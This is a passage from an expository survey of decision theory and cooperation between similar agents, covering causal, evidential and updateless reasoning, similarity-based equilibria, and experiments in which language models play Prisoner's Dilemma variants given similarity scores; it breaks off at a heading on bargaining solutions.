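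Another writer on LessWrong argued that such players will defect against each other. In their causal graph, a node for the ideal theory's output has arrows to two nodes, one for each player's approximation, and each approximation has an arrow to its own player's act. To work out what would happen if its algorithm returned "cooperate", a player sets the value of its own approximation, which cuts the arrow from the ideal theory and removes the only connection to the other player. The other player's chance of cooperating is then the same whether the first player's algorithm returns "cooperate" or "defect", so defecting has the higher expected payoff, as it does under CDT.

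The players can't count on using the same approximation, because there are countless ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference breaks the connection. The writer compared this with a CDT player who regards an exact physical duplicate as literally themselves. That player would cooperate with the duplicate, but would stop as soon as one of their rooms was painted a slightly different colour.

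The proposed remedy is to replace *P*(*o*; *a*) in the formula for TDT with the conditional probability *P*(*o* | *a*), the probability of outcome *o* given that the computation returns *a*. The player's own output is then evidence about the ideal theory's output, and so about the other player's approximation.

For example, suppose that each approximation agrees with the ideal theory with probability *r*, independently of the other, and that the player starts out thinking the ideal theory equally likely to say "cooperate" or "defect". The chance that the players match is *r*² + (1 − *r*)². The expected payoffs when *r* is 90% are:

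| Rule | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Setting one's own approximation | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Conditioning on one's own output | 2.46 | 1.72 |

The player who conditions cooperates as long as *r* is above about 83%.

This works only while the player is unsure of the ideal theory's answer. Once the player knows that the answer is "cooperate", they learn nothing more about the other player from their own output. The other player will cooperate with probability 90% either way, so defecting is worth 4.6 and cooperating 2.7. The writer allowed for this by assuming that the players don't know the answer. But a player who has just followed the argument for cooperating may well think they do, and then the correlation disappears.

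Conditioning has other drawbacks. It brings back the chewing gum problem, in which a correlation caused by a gene looks like a reason to give up something harmless, and it gives what many regard as the wrong answer in a logical version of that problem. It also does not ensure cooperation, because if two designers start their systems from slightly different principles and let them develop separately, the correlation between the systems may be too weak. The writer claimed only that conditioning is preferable for someone who wants an updateless theory to cooperate reliably with similar opponents, and denied that any neutral standard could show one of the theories to be correct.

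The best defense of interventions came from a commenter, who argued that the objection reads too much into the nodes. People add nodes for computations to a causal graph to get a useful model of what happens when they decide. The history of a player's software doesn't determine where the nodes go, and players with different purposes may draw them differently. Two players who use slightly different approximations could therefore draw a single node for "what this kind of reasoning recommends in a simple Prisoner's Dilemma", with a slightly unreliable arrow to the other player's act.

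In the example, a player who sets this broader node expects the other to follow it with probability *r*. If the player's own act is certain to follow their decision, they cooperate when *r* is above 5/7, or about 71%. This threshold is lower than the 83% needed with conditional probabilities, because the player treats the other's approximation as the only source of error.

Another reply is that the Prisoner's Dilemma is simple enough for both players to work out exactly what the ideal theory recommends, even if they have to approximate it in other problems. They would then share a node for easy problems. The reply is plausible for the textbook game, but less so when a player must also judge who the opponent is.

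The broader node still needs a justification. A player who could draw nodes at will might draw one for the reasoning of all intelligent beings and conclude that everyone else will make the same choice. To justify a node, the player needs evidence that the other player's choice would vary with it, and largely the same evidence supports a conditional probability. The two methods will therefore often agree in an ordinary encounter between similar players, but they still differ when the correlation comes from something like the gene.

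### Correlations that no observation can check

Both methods require the player to estimate how the other player would act in each of two cases, only one of which will occur. A post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, argues that such estimates have no objectively correct value.

In its example, Alice and Bob can read each other's code, but the programs are too complex for either to predict what the other will do. Alice notices that the programs have a similar structure, or that the same training method produced both. This makes her think they are more likely to return the same answer, so she assigns high probabilities to "both cooperate" and "both defect" and low ones to the two mixed outcomes. These probabilities don't require either program to influence the other.

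Alice can't check her belief about what Bob would do if she made the other choice. If she cooperates, she finds out what Bob does in that case, but never what he would have done if she had defected. Some disagreements about mathematics have the same problem. Two people who disagree about a digit of pi can calculate it, but if they disagree about whether some theorem would still be true if the second digit of pi were 9, they can't calculate the answer, because there is no world with that digit in which to run the calculation.

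Two reasoners could therefore agree about everything they can check and still disagree permanently about how strongly their choices are correlated. Suppose Alice is considering a commitment that she hopes Bob will reciprocate. Using her methods, she predicts that he would react badly, so she doesn't make it. Bob, using his own methods, concludes that he would have reciprocated. Both lose the benefit, and since Alice never made the commitment, neither sees a prediction fail. The same thing can happen each time they meet.

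The problem affects even logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve those probabilities as they learn which statements are true. With unlucky starting assumptions, two of them can go on forever without cooperating, even as their mathematical predictions become arbitrarily accurate. They could start cooperating by occasionally choosing at random and learning from the results, but random choices can also destroy cooperation that already exists. Talking may not help, because Alice and Bob may disagree about what a promise implies about the program that made it.

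The author nevertheless expected reasoners who are good at mathematics to develop much the same methods for judging such cases, and estimated a chance of about 20% that superintelligent AI systems trying hard to coordinate would fail for this reason. The difficulty is also smaller for close copies, which start with the same methods and will probably reach the same estimate. It is greatest for strangers, who may have to agree on how similar they are before either can rely on the similarity.

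### Similarity as mutual information

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account of players who learn how similar they are. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own policy as separate. The paper's embedded agent chooses by EDT and has beliefs about whole universes, each containing its own policy and everything else, including the other players. Whenever it acts, it learns something about which universe it is in, and therefore about the other players.

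Meulemans and colleagues define functional similarity in terms of these beliefs. Let π be the agent's policy and ν its environment, and let *w* give the agent's prior probabilities. The degree of functional similarity in a universe made up of π and ν is

*S* = log [ *w*(π, ν) / (*w*(π) × *w*(ν)) ].

If the agent considers its policy and its environment unrelated, *w*(π, ν) equals *w*(π) × *w*(ν), and *S* is 0. The probability-weighted average of *S* over all universes is the mutual information between policy and environment. It measures how much the agent would learn about one from finding out the other.

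Suppose there are only two policies, "cooperate" and "defect", and each is equally likely. The other player is a copy with probability 1/2, and otherwise chooses independently. The players then match with probability 3/4, and the mutual information is about 0.19 bits. It is 1 bit if the other player is certain to be a copy, but also if the other player is certain to do the opposite. A high value therefore shows that the policies are related, but doesn't show whether they match. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can pick up links other than functional similarity.

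Meulemans and colleagues argue that a reasoner who prefers simple explanations will expect some similarity. The Solomonoff prior is the standard formal version of this preference. It gives a universe a weight of about 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. If a policy takes 100 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it takes little more than 100 bits, because the program can use the same description twice. A universe with two unrelated policies of that length takes about 200 bits, so its weight is smaller by a factor of about 2^100. Meulemans and colleagues proved that under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy and environment are never entirely unrelated, whichever programming language one uses to measure length. They also proved that some pairs have an arbitrarily high degree of similarity.

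The proof does not show that a given stranger is probably a copy. The factor of 2^100 comes from comparing the copy with a single unrelated policy. But there may be about 2^100 policies of that length, and together they can have as much weight as the copy. The overall probability of a copy then depends on the choice of programming language.

That probability can decide whether the players ever cooperate. In one of their examples, two embedded agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round, so neither has any reason to build a reputation. They are in fact copies, but don't know it. Each begins with a probability α that the other is a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same range of policies. Let *m*ₖ be the prior probability that a policy drawn in this way defects *k* times in a row against a player who also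 defects. After *k* rounds of mutual defection, the agents start to cooperate if

α > *m*ₖ / (1 + *m*ₖ).

Before the first round, *m*₀ is 1, so α must be above 1/2. Each round in which both defect is further evidence that they are copies, so the threshold falls. How far it can fall depends on how common permanent defectors are among the possible policies. If they make up 5%, the threshold falls towards 4.8%, and agents who start with an α of 10% eventually cooperate and keep cooperating. If they make up 20%, the threshold never falls below 16.7%, and the same agents defect forever.

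Players who meet only once have no such history and must rely on their initial estimate. The threshold of 1/2 applies to payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold lies between 1/3 and 1/2, depending on how often a player who isn't a copy would cooperate.

Meulemans and colleagues also define when such cooperation is stable. In a Nash equilibrium, the usual standard in game theory, no player can gain by changing their policy while everyone else's stays the same. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player's policy is the best one given its own beliefs, including beliefs about what its act would reveal about the others, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Mutual cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies if each player believes that the other will cooperate if and only if it does, because both then cooperate and neither belief is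 contradicted.

This definition is weak because neither player ever tests the belief that defecting would bring defection. Two players who would each have cooperated regardless could hold the same belief, and it would still satisfy the definition. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in the more general setting where players must also learn how their actions affect their rewards, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For instance, a player may be convinced that any change of policy would be catastrophic, and so never find out otherwise.

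Their embedded equilibrium is stricter because all players must use the same account of how their policies are related when they consider a different choice. Mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium if the players are twins under that account, but not if they are independent. In repeated games, agents who start with identical beliefs converge on behaviour close to an embedded equilibrium, as long as those beliefs give some probability to the truth. The theory shows that cooperation between similar players can be consistent and stable, but it doesn't provide the account of similarity that the players need.

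### A checklist

Before cooperating on grounds of similarity, a player can work through these questions:

1. Would the other player's choice change if mine did? If it would stay the same, defect, even if the other is certain to cooperate.
2. Does the similarity concern this decision? A shared background, or agreement on other problems, matters only if it affects how both players reason here.
3. Does the other player's decision theory take the dependence into account? An exact copy of a CDT player still defects.
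4. Do both players have the same relevant information, including the information that they are similar?
5. Does the other player know that I know this? If not, lower the estimate.
6. Does the game stay the same when the players swap seats and utility functions? If it doesn't, find another reason to expect the same choice.
7. Would the other player reconsider when I do? If I can find a reason to defect at the last moment, so can a copy, but a player who reached the same view by another route may not.
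8. Does my estimate of the dependence rest on anything other than past matches? Matches alone cannot show what the other would have done if I had chosen differently.
9. Is the dependence strong enough for these payoffs, after allowing for doubt about each of the answers above?

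## Measuring similarity and acting on a score

Players who cannot read each other's code may still have some measure of how alike they are. For instance, a platform that hosts both might compare their past decisions and tell them that they agree 80% of the time. Such a number is a similarity score.

A player can do much less with a score than with code. They cannot prove anything from it, and they have to trust that whoever calculated it compared something relevant. It also matters whether the score depends on how the player plans to act. If it does, a player who intends to defect will look less similar, and the other player can respond to that. If it doesn't, defecting has no causal downside, and the dispute between CDT and EDT starts again.

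### Scores that respond to the player's policy

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, studied games in which the score depends on the policies the players choose. Each player submits a policy, a rule for choosing a move based on how different the two submitted policies are. A difference of 0 means that the policies look identical. Each policy takes the difference as input, usually with some random noise added, and outputs a move.

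The simplest policies cooperate if the difference they see is at most some threshold, and otherwise defect. Such a policy consists of a single number, θ₁ for player 1 and θ₂ for player 2, so there is an obvious way to measure how far apart two of them are:

difference = |θ₁ − θ₂| + noise.

Each player gets their own noise, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose player 1 submits a threshold of 1/2 and player 2 submits 3/4. The thresholds are 1/4 apart, so player 1 cooperates if their noise is at most 1/4, a 25% chance, and player 2 cooperates if theirs is at most 1/2, a 50% chance.

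If both players submit a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, neither can gain by changing their own threshold. If player 1 lowers their threshold by a small amount *d*, they defect with probability 2*d*, because the threshold has fallen by *d* and the difference has also grown by *d*. Player 2's threshold is unchanged, but player 2 also sees the larger difference and so defects with probability *d*. With these payoffs, defecting always raises player 1's payoff by 1, and player 2's defection always lowers it by 3. Player 1's expected payoff therefore changes by 2*d* − 3*d* = −*d*. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because player 1 already always cooperates and would only look less similar.

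With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this equilibrium disappears. Defecting against a cooperator now brings an extra 2, so a player who lowers the threshold slightly gains about 4*d* − 3*d*. The highest threshold that both players can keep is 2/3. Each then cooperates two thirds of the time and expects a payoff of about 2.56, compared with 3 if both always cooperated.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 and the noise follows a bell curve, the shared threshold cannot be higher than the most likely value of the noise. The players therefore cooperate at most half the time.

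As with programs that read each other's code, a CDT player can submit a cooperative policy for purely causal reasons, because the player's choice of threshold affects the number that the opponent's policy receives.

The main theorem is that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium under some measure of difference if it gives each player at least as much as they could secure against an opponent trying to minimize their payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that threshold is the payoff for mutual defection. In the proof, each player submits the policy "play my agreed part if the difference is 0, and otherwise punish". The measure returns 0 if both players submitted exactly the agreed policies and 1 otherwise. A single yes-or-no signal can therefore support every cooperative outcome that full access to the code can.

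The measure in that proof tests for an exact match, as CliqueBot does, except that someone outside the game runs the test. This has little to do with similarity in the ordinary sense. The measure can also sustain unequal bargains, such as one in which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates two thirds of the time.

A second theorem rules out such bargains when the similarity measure is more natural. The measure must treat both players alike, and no policy may look more similar to a given policy than that policy's own copy does. A player must also be able to look as different as possible while making any move. Finally, each player's move must add a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. Under these conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff, because a player who was getting less could do better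 by submitting a copy of the other's policy. Payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 meet the payoff condition, but 5, 3, 1 and 0 do not.

### Teaching networks to use the difference

Because an equilibrium is of limited use if learning systems never find it, Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a harder version of the dilemma, in which each move is a mathematical function. A network cooperates more the closer its function is to one target, and defects more the closer it is to another. Each network's payoff is −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. The networks took turns adjusting to each other's current policy.

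Starting from random settings, the networks ended up at or near mutual defection in all 26 runs, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating only with similar policies works well against an opponent that does the same. But defecting is always better against an opponent that ignores the difference between the policies, so neither network could gain by being the first to cooperate this way.

The researchers then gave each network preliminary training against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. In all 28 runs, this produced a network that cooperated when the difference was small and moved towards defection as the difference grew. After the networks trained against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all the runs was −2.77, slightly closer to the payoff for full cooperation than to that for full defection, and the two partners'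 payoffs differed by only about 0.04.

The networks cooperated almost fully just after the preliminary training, but less once each began to optimise against the other. A random network is also unusually easy to tell from a copy. An opponent that has learned to defect may look much more like a copy, and Oesterheld and colleagues warn that networks trained this way may cooperate with opponents that are too different from them.

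### When the other player follows with probability *b*

A similarity score announced before the game stays fixed whatever the players then decide. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) proposes an equilibrium for this case. Both players start with the same strategy, and a player who considers switching expects the other to make the same switch with probability *b*, the similarity score, and otherwise to keep the original strategy. The players are in a similarity equilibrium if neither expects to gain from any switch. This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium when *b* is 0, and when *b* is 1 both players use whichever common strategy gives them the highest payoff.

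Suppose first that the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and that players can only switch completely from one move to the other. A player who leaves mutual defection faces an opponent who keeps defecting unless that opponent also switches, and the same holds for leaving mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is stable up to *b* = 1/3 and mutual cooperation is stable from *b* = 1/2, the same thresholds as for a TDT player facing these two kinds of opponent.

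Kundu and colleagues' definition also lets players randomise, which makes both mutual defection and mutual cooperation harder to sustain. Suppose both players are defecting, and one considers cooperating with a small probability ε. This lowers that player's expected payoff by about ε, because cooperating against a defector brings 0 instead of 1. But the other player will then cooperate with probability *b*ε. Because the two randomise separately, the first player will nearly always be defecting when the other cooperates, and will get 5 instead of 1. The switch is worth making if 4*b* is more than 1. Similarly, when both are cooperating, a player gains by defecting with a small probability unless 3*b* is at least 2.

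| A player can switch to | Mutual defection is stable | Mutual cooperation is stable |
|---|---|---|
| the other move only | up to *b* = 1/3 | from *b* = 1/2 |
| any mixture of the two moves | up to *b* = 1/4 | from *b* = 2/3 |

If mixtures are possible and *b* lies between 1/4 and 2/3, each player cooperates with probability (4*b* − 1)/(1 + *b*) in equilibrium. For example, a score of 40% gives a probability of about 43%. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, all four thresholds are exactly 1/2.

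Kundu and colleagues also proved a lower limit on how badly similar players can do. Let *R* be the gap between a player's best and worst possible payoffs. In any similarity equilibrium between two players, each gets at least

(payoff if both used some other common strategy) − *R* × (1 − *b*).

This lower limit holds because a player who switches gets the full benefit of the new strategy with probability *b*, and otherwise gets at most *R* less. If switching would still raise the player's payoff, the players were not in equilibrium. Adding the players' limits gives a lower limit on their total welfare. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a score of 90%, the limit is 3 − 0.5, or 2.5 each. The players do better than this because mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium at that score. With *n* players who all have the same score, *b* becomes *b*ⁿ⁻¹, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the group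 grows.

The limit applies only where an equilibrium exists. Every symmetric game with two players and two moves has one at every score, but Kundu and colleagues found a game with three moves that has none at any score strictly between 0 and 1.

They offer the equilibrium as a description of how some agents behave, and do not try to settle whether agents ought to behave that way.

### Nine language models

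To test how language models respond to a similarity score, Kundu and colleagues had nine of them play a single round with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They told each model to maximize its own points, and added that the other agent's decision-making was, for example, 70% similar to its own. They defined similarity as how similarly the two agents reasoned and reached conclusions when facing the same strategic problem, and said that the other agent had the same information. An earlier, vaguer wording had led the models to interpret "similar" in at least three incompatible ways.

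The score ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and each model answered ten times at each step, giving a probability for each move. When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected practically every time. With a score, the models behaved as follows:

| Model | Cooperation as the score rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | None at 0%; a sharp switch to full cooperation, complete by a score of 60% to 80% |
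| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | None at 0%; a gradual rise over several steps, complete by 60% to 80% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0%; complete by 60% to 80% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rises to 70% at a score of 80%, then falls to nothing |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both moves at every score, with a slow rise |

The switching point alone is not enough to tell what the six models that switched assumed about the other player. If the other player defects when it doesn't follow the model's choice, cooperating has the higher expected payoff above a score of 50%. If it does the opposite of that choice instead, the threshold is 75%. The lowest scores tested above those two thresholds were 60% and 80%.

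When Gemini reasoned at greater length, its gradual rise in cooperation became a sharp switch near a score of 50%, as the similarity equilibrium predicts. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5 and then to 10, and the payoff for exploiting a cooperator to 6 and then 11, lowered the predicted threshold to 20% and then 10%. With these payoffs, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate almost fully at scores between 10% and 30%. Multiplying every payoff by the same number, which leaves the threshold unchanged, made no real difference.

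Wording affected some models' choices more than it should have. A player who is 70% similar is also 30% different, but when the researchers stated the score as a difference, Gemma cooperated only when it was 0%, and Claude Haiku always defected. Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini behaved much as before.

The models also did worse in a group. In a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, the predicted threshold is again a similarity score of 50%. Gemini contributed at high rates from a score of 60%. DeepSeek's contribution rate never exceeded 42% at any score. Gemma contributed only at a score of 100%, and then at most 42% of the time. Claude Haiku never contributed.

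A low score can also be ambiguous. When the score was 0% in Chicken, Gemma always drove straight. The argument was that a completely different player would make the opposite choice and swerve. In the similarity equilibrium, a score of 0 means only that the other player's choice is independent.

### Where the number comes from

The scores in these experiments were invented. In a further round, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from a particular test both agents had taken. Some of the tests were obviously relevant to the game, such as a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Another was a survey of career interests, with questions such as how much the agent would like to drive a bus. In two others, an outside process tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent, so the score was random.

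The researchers urged the models to think hard about how important the test was, but naming a different test made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the coins and dice as noise, and at a score of 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen had already cooperated in the first round when they heard only that somebody had calculated a score, not its value. People can behave similarly. Kundu and colleagues cite a finding that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

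Naming a test did stop Claude Haiku's cooperation from collapsing at scores above 80%, and it stayed high from about 60% upwards. The earlier collapse therefore did not reflect a settled policy of distrusting near-copies.

Kundu and colleagues then calculated real scores for the five models, using 150 questions from each of four tests. One method was to count how often two models gave the same answer. The other was to show a model its opponent's answers and explanations, without its own, and ask how similar the two of them were. The models then played each other knowing only the resulting number. In this table of average payoffs, 1 would mean constant mutual defection and 2 constant mutual cooperation:

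| Test | Score from matching answers | Score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Expert exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models rated one another as highly similar on every test. Their ratings and the scores from matching answers ranged from 62% to 99%, except on the exam, where the answers matched far less often. The models still rated one another as similar after giving different answers to the same exam questions, and then cooperated. The ratings depended more on which model was judging than on which model was being judged. They also fell when the judge saw the answers without the explanations.

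Matching answers can also overstate how similarly two players reason. Two players who guess at random on the two-option moral questions will agree about 49% of the time. Suppose two models agree on 75% of such questions because they reason alike on some and guess on the rest. They then reason alike on only half of them. The threshold for payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 is 50%, so the raw agreement rate would place the models well above the threshold when they are exactly on it. Kundu and colleagues did tell the models what random guessing would score. But some of the questions were also very easy, such as whether a lifeguard should rescue a drowning swimmer, and agreement on those is no sign that two players would treat a Prisoner's Dilemma alike.

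Similarity scores compare well with other arrangements in how much cooperation they produce. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Tewolde, 2026) measures cooperation on a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (full cooperation). Contracts that let players pay each other reached 0.80, and a mediator who could play on their behalf reached 0.70. Scores based on matching answers to the personality and moral tests reached about 0.72, though with a slightly different set of models. Tewolde nevertheless calls the cooperation from similarity scores "poorly grounded". Announcing a score of 100% to everybody would probably produce even more cooperation, at least among models that respond to scores, but nobody would learn anything about who was similar to whom.

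### Shared identity, shared reasoning and shared history

In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven language models to separate the effect of being the same model from the effect of reaching the same decisions. When the other player's decisions were correlated with their own, the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves. Their apparent loyalty to copies therefore came from inferring how the other player would choose.

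Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be "rational" pushed some families of models in opposite directions. Players who are all trying to be rational may therefore still disagree, as Hofstadter's friends did.

Players might also infer their similarity from experience instead of being told. Meulemans and colleagues developed a theory that defines similarity as the mutual information between an agent's policy and its environment, and later applied it to language models. In that 2026 study, as Kundu and colleagues describe it, the models see either a full record of their past games with each other or a record of how each played against the same scripted opponents. The models then judge how alike they are and make a final decision.

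A record of a player's past moves holds more information than a similarity score. A player who has seen the other cooperate with everyone, including defectors, can tell that the other's choice doesn't depend on anybody else's. Kundu and colleagues withheld such records during play so that any effect had to come from the score. If two players have only met each other, their moves may match because each was reacting to the other, as two tit-for-tat players do. Games against scripted opponents avoid this confusion.

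### What the models wrote about their choices

Kundu and colleagues also collected the reasoning the models wrote before answering, and had another language model check it for 17 kinds of justification. Maximizing one's own payoff was important for every model at every score. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose and appeared in up to 96% of the texts. The models rarely mentioned the players' combined welfare, so by their own account they cooperated because they thought it would increase their own payoffs.

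Many of them worked out the threshold explicitly. At a score of 40%, Qwen calculated that cooperating was worth 0.8 and defecting 1, and that cooperating would be better only above 50%, so it defected. In most texts, the assumption was that a player who didn't follow would defect, but in a few it was that the player would make the opposite choice.

These texts help explain Claude Haiku's odd decline. In one answer at a score of 80%, it valued cooperating at 1.6 and defecting at 1.4, and cooperated. In another at 100%, it argued that both players reason identically, that defection is the dominant move for both, and that both will therefore defect. GPT-5.4 mini made the same argument at 100%. This is the causal theorist's reply to Hofstadter. A score of 80% lends itself to a calculation with probabilities, whereas at 100% it may be more natural to ask what the single rational answer is. The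 researchers did not test this explanation.

Models may also become more receptive to the argument for cooperating as they improve. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models expressed attitudes more favourable to EDT.

A model's written reasoning is evidence of which arguments it considered, though it may not record everything that led to the choice. The reasoning does not show that those arguments were true of the opponent. In the first tests, the researchers chose the similarity score themselves, so a model that cooperated at a score of 90% would have written the same justification whoever it was facing.

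The models' choices have a similar limitation. Suppose two players both cooperate whenever the score is at least 60%, and both see 80%. Their moves match because they saw the same number. If one of them defected this time, the other would still see 80% and cooperate, and the defector would get 3 instead of 2. In Oesterheld and colleagues' games, by contrast, a player who adopted a more selfish rule would have changed the score.

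Choices are more informative when an experimenter alters the problem and several players adjust in the same way. When cooperation became more valuable, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma all began cooperating at much lower similarity scores, while GPT-5.4 mini's threshold did not change. This suggests that the three were doing much the same calculation about this game, which is better evidence of a logical dependence between their decisions than agreement about personality or morals. The evidence is still indirect, because the experimenter changed the payoffs they all saw and could not change one model's decision to see whether another's would change too.

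Even two copies of one model may be less closely linked than they seem. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and in these tests the same model, given the same score, sometimes argued for cooperating in one answer and for defecting in the next. At a score of 80%, Claude Haiku cooperated 70% of the time, so two separate runs would make the same move only 58% of the time.

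## Choosing a joint strategy when the players or payoffs differ

Two players who are sure to decide alike still have to work out what to decide. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 this is easy, because they will either both cooperate or both defect, and each prefers 3 to 1. With other payoffs, both may do best by cooperating only some of the time. If the players want different things, each may prefer a different outcome, and their similarity doesn't determine which one to choose.

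### When similar players should randomise

Hofstadter's check on randomising came out in favour of certain cooperation, but that result depends on the payoffs. Raise the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 10. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but if each player independently cooperates with probability *c*, each has an expected payoff of

3*c*² + 10*c*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *c*)² = 1 + 8*c* − 6*c*²,

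which is highest when *c* is 2/3. Each player then expects about 3.67, so similar players who always cooperate do worse than they could. Randomising pays whenever the temptation is above 6, because a defector and a cooperator then get more between them than two cooperators do.

The players need separate sources of randomness. All of the gain comes from the cases where one defects and the other cooperates, which happen four times in nine. If both used the same digits of pi to choose their moves, they would always make the same move and average only 2.33. A shared coin helps only if the players can tell themselves apart. If they are numbered, for instance, player 1 can defect on heads and player 2 on tails while the other cooperates, and each averages 5.

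They also have to stick to what they draw. A player who draws "cooperate" expects 2 from cooperating and 7 from defecting, assuming the other player still cooperates two thirds of the time. But the other player can reason the same way, and if both ignore the draw and defect, each gets 1. The players therefore have to choose the probability as a policy before either draws, as in UDT1.1.

In some games, players who reason alike can succeed only by randomizing. *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (Hofstadter, 1983) describes a trillionaire who writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a billion dollars to the one who sends a telegram, provided that nobody else does. If all twenty or none of them send one, nobody wins. Their best strategy is for each to send a telegram with probability 1/20, which gives a 38% chance that exactly one arrives.

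These figures apply when the players are certain to use the same probability. In Kundu and colleagues' similarity equilibrium, the other player copies a change of strategy only with probability *b*. With payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0, each player then cooperates with probability (9*b* − 1)/(6 + 6*b*), or never if *b* is below 1/9. This probability is 2/3 when *b* is 1 and about 0.57 when *b* is 0.8.

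Ties cause a different problem. *Superrational types* (Tohmé and Viglizzo, 2018) proved that every symmetric game has at least one outcome that superrational players could choose, but some games have several. For example, two friends may want to eat together and like sushi and pizza equally. If they are exact copies, they will break the tie in the same way and meet, but if they reason alike in everything except how they break ties, they may go to different restaurants. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) points out that having several equally good answers contradicts superrationality's premise that reason leads everyone to the same answer.

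### Many deals that both players prefer to defecting

A small difference in payoffs may not matter. If Bob gets 7 for defecting against a cooperator and Alice only 5, the game fails the swapping test, but mutual cooperation is still the only outcome that both prefer to mutual defection. Fourny extends this idea to other games by working out what each player can guarantee themselves, discarding every outcome that isn't better than that for both, and repeating the process with the remaining outcomes. In some games this eliminates every outcome, but if a single one remains, it is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse.

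Players who can randomise have many more deals to choose from, even with the ordinary payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If Bob always cooperates and Alice cooperates half the time, Alice averages 4 and Bob 1.5. Both prefer this to the 1 they would get from mutual defection. Bob gains from such a deal as long as Alice defects less than two thirds of the time.

Vladimir Nesov questioned on LessWrong whether TDT players would always cooperate with each other. He agreed that they would in a fully symmetric game, but thought this was just superrationality. In some other cases, he expected them to settle on a different mixed strategy on the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes. Another participant objected that players who can read each other's code don't need symmetry, because each can check that the other will cooperate in return. Checking could let them keep to a deal, but it doesn't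 determine which deal they would choose, since a player in a stronger position might hold out for a payoff above 3.

Logical dependence between the players' choices doesn't single out one deal either. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, uses dependency equilibria, in which each player's choice is the best one given what it would reveal about the others' choices. He proved that any outcome at least as good for everyone as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. This includes both mutual cooperation and the deal worth 4 to Alice and 1.5 to Bob. For the second to qualify, Bob only has to believe that Alice would defect if he turned it down.

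A game that LessWrong users discussed shows the difficulty. Two programs read each other's code, and each outputs a whole number. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each program gets its own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. Any pair that adds up to exactly 10 is stable, because neither program can get more by changing only its own number. There are eleven such pairs, from 0 and 10 to 10 and 0.

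Exact copies must name the same number, so they name 5. Programs that are only similar may name different numbers, and if they have different goals, it isn't clear what making the same choice would mean. It could mean taking the same number of dollars or getting the same benefit, and these differ if a dollar is worth more to one program than to the other. Choosing the best response to the opponent's choice doesn't solve the problem either. A program that did this would name 1 against a program that always names 9, which gives other designers a reason to submit programs that always name 9.

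*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives an example in which three similar players can send each other pieces of cake but cannot talk.

| Player | Has | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one strawberry cake, one vanilla | vanilla twice as much as strawberry |
| 2 | three vanilla cakes | strawberry four times as much as vanilla |
| 3 | one strawberry cake | both equally |

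All three players would be better off if player 1 had one strawberry cake and two vanilla cakes, player 2 had one strawberry cake, and player 3 had two vanilla cakes, but the same is true of infinitely many other divisions. If player 1 sends player 2 some strawberry cake, player 1 may expect some vanilla in return but can't tell how much. According to Oesterheld, this is because the players don't know what their choices correlate with.

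The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) draws the same distinction for advanced AI systems. Agents that all see the value of cooperating may still insist on different Pareto-optimal outcomes. The post also expresses doubt that two such agents would be so closely linked that if one demanded more than its fair share, the other would too. In the number-naming game, that link stops a copy from naming 6.

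### Bargaining solutions

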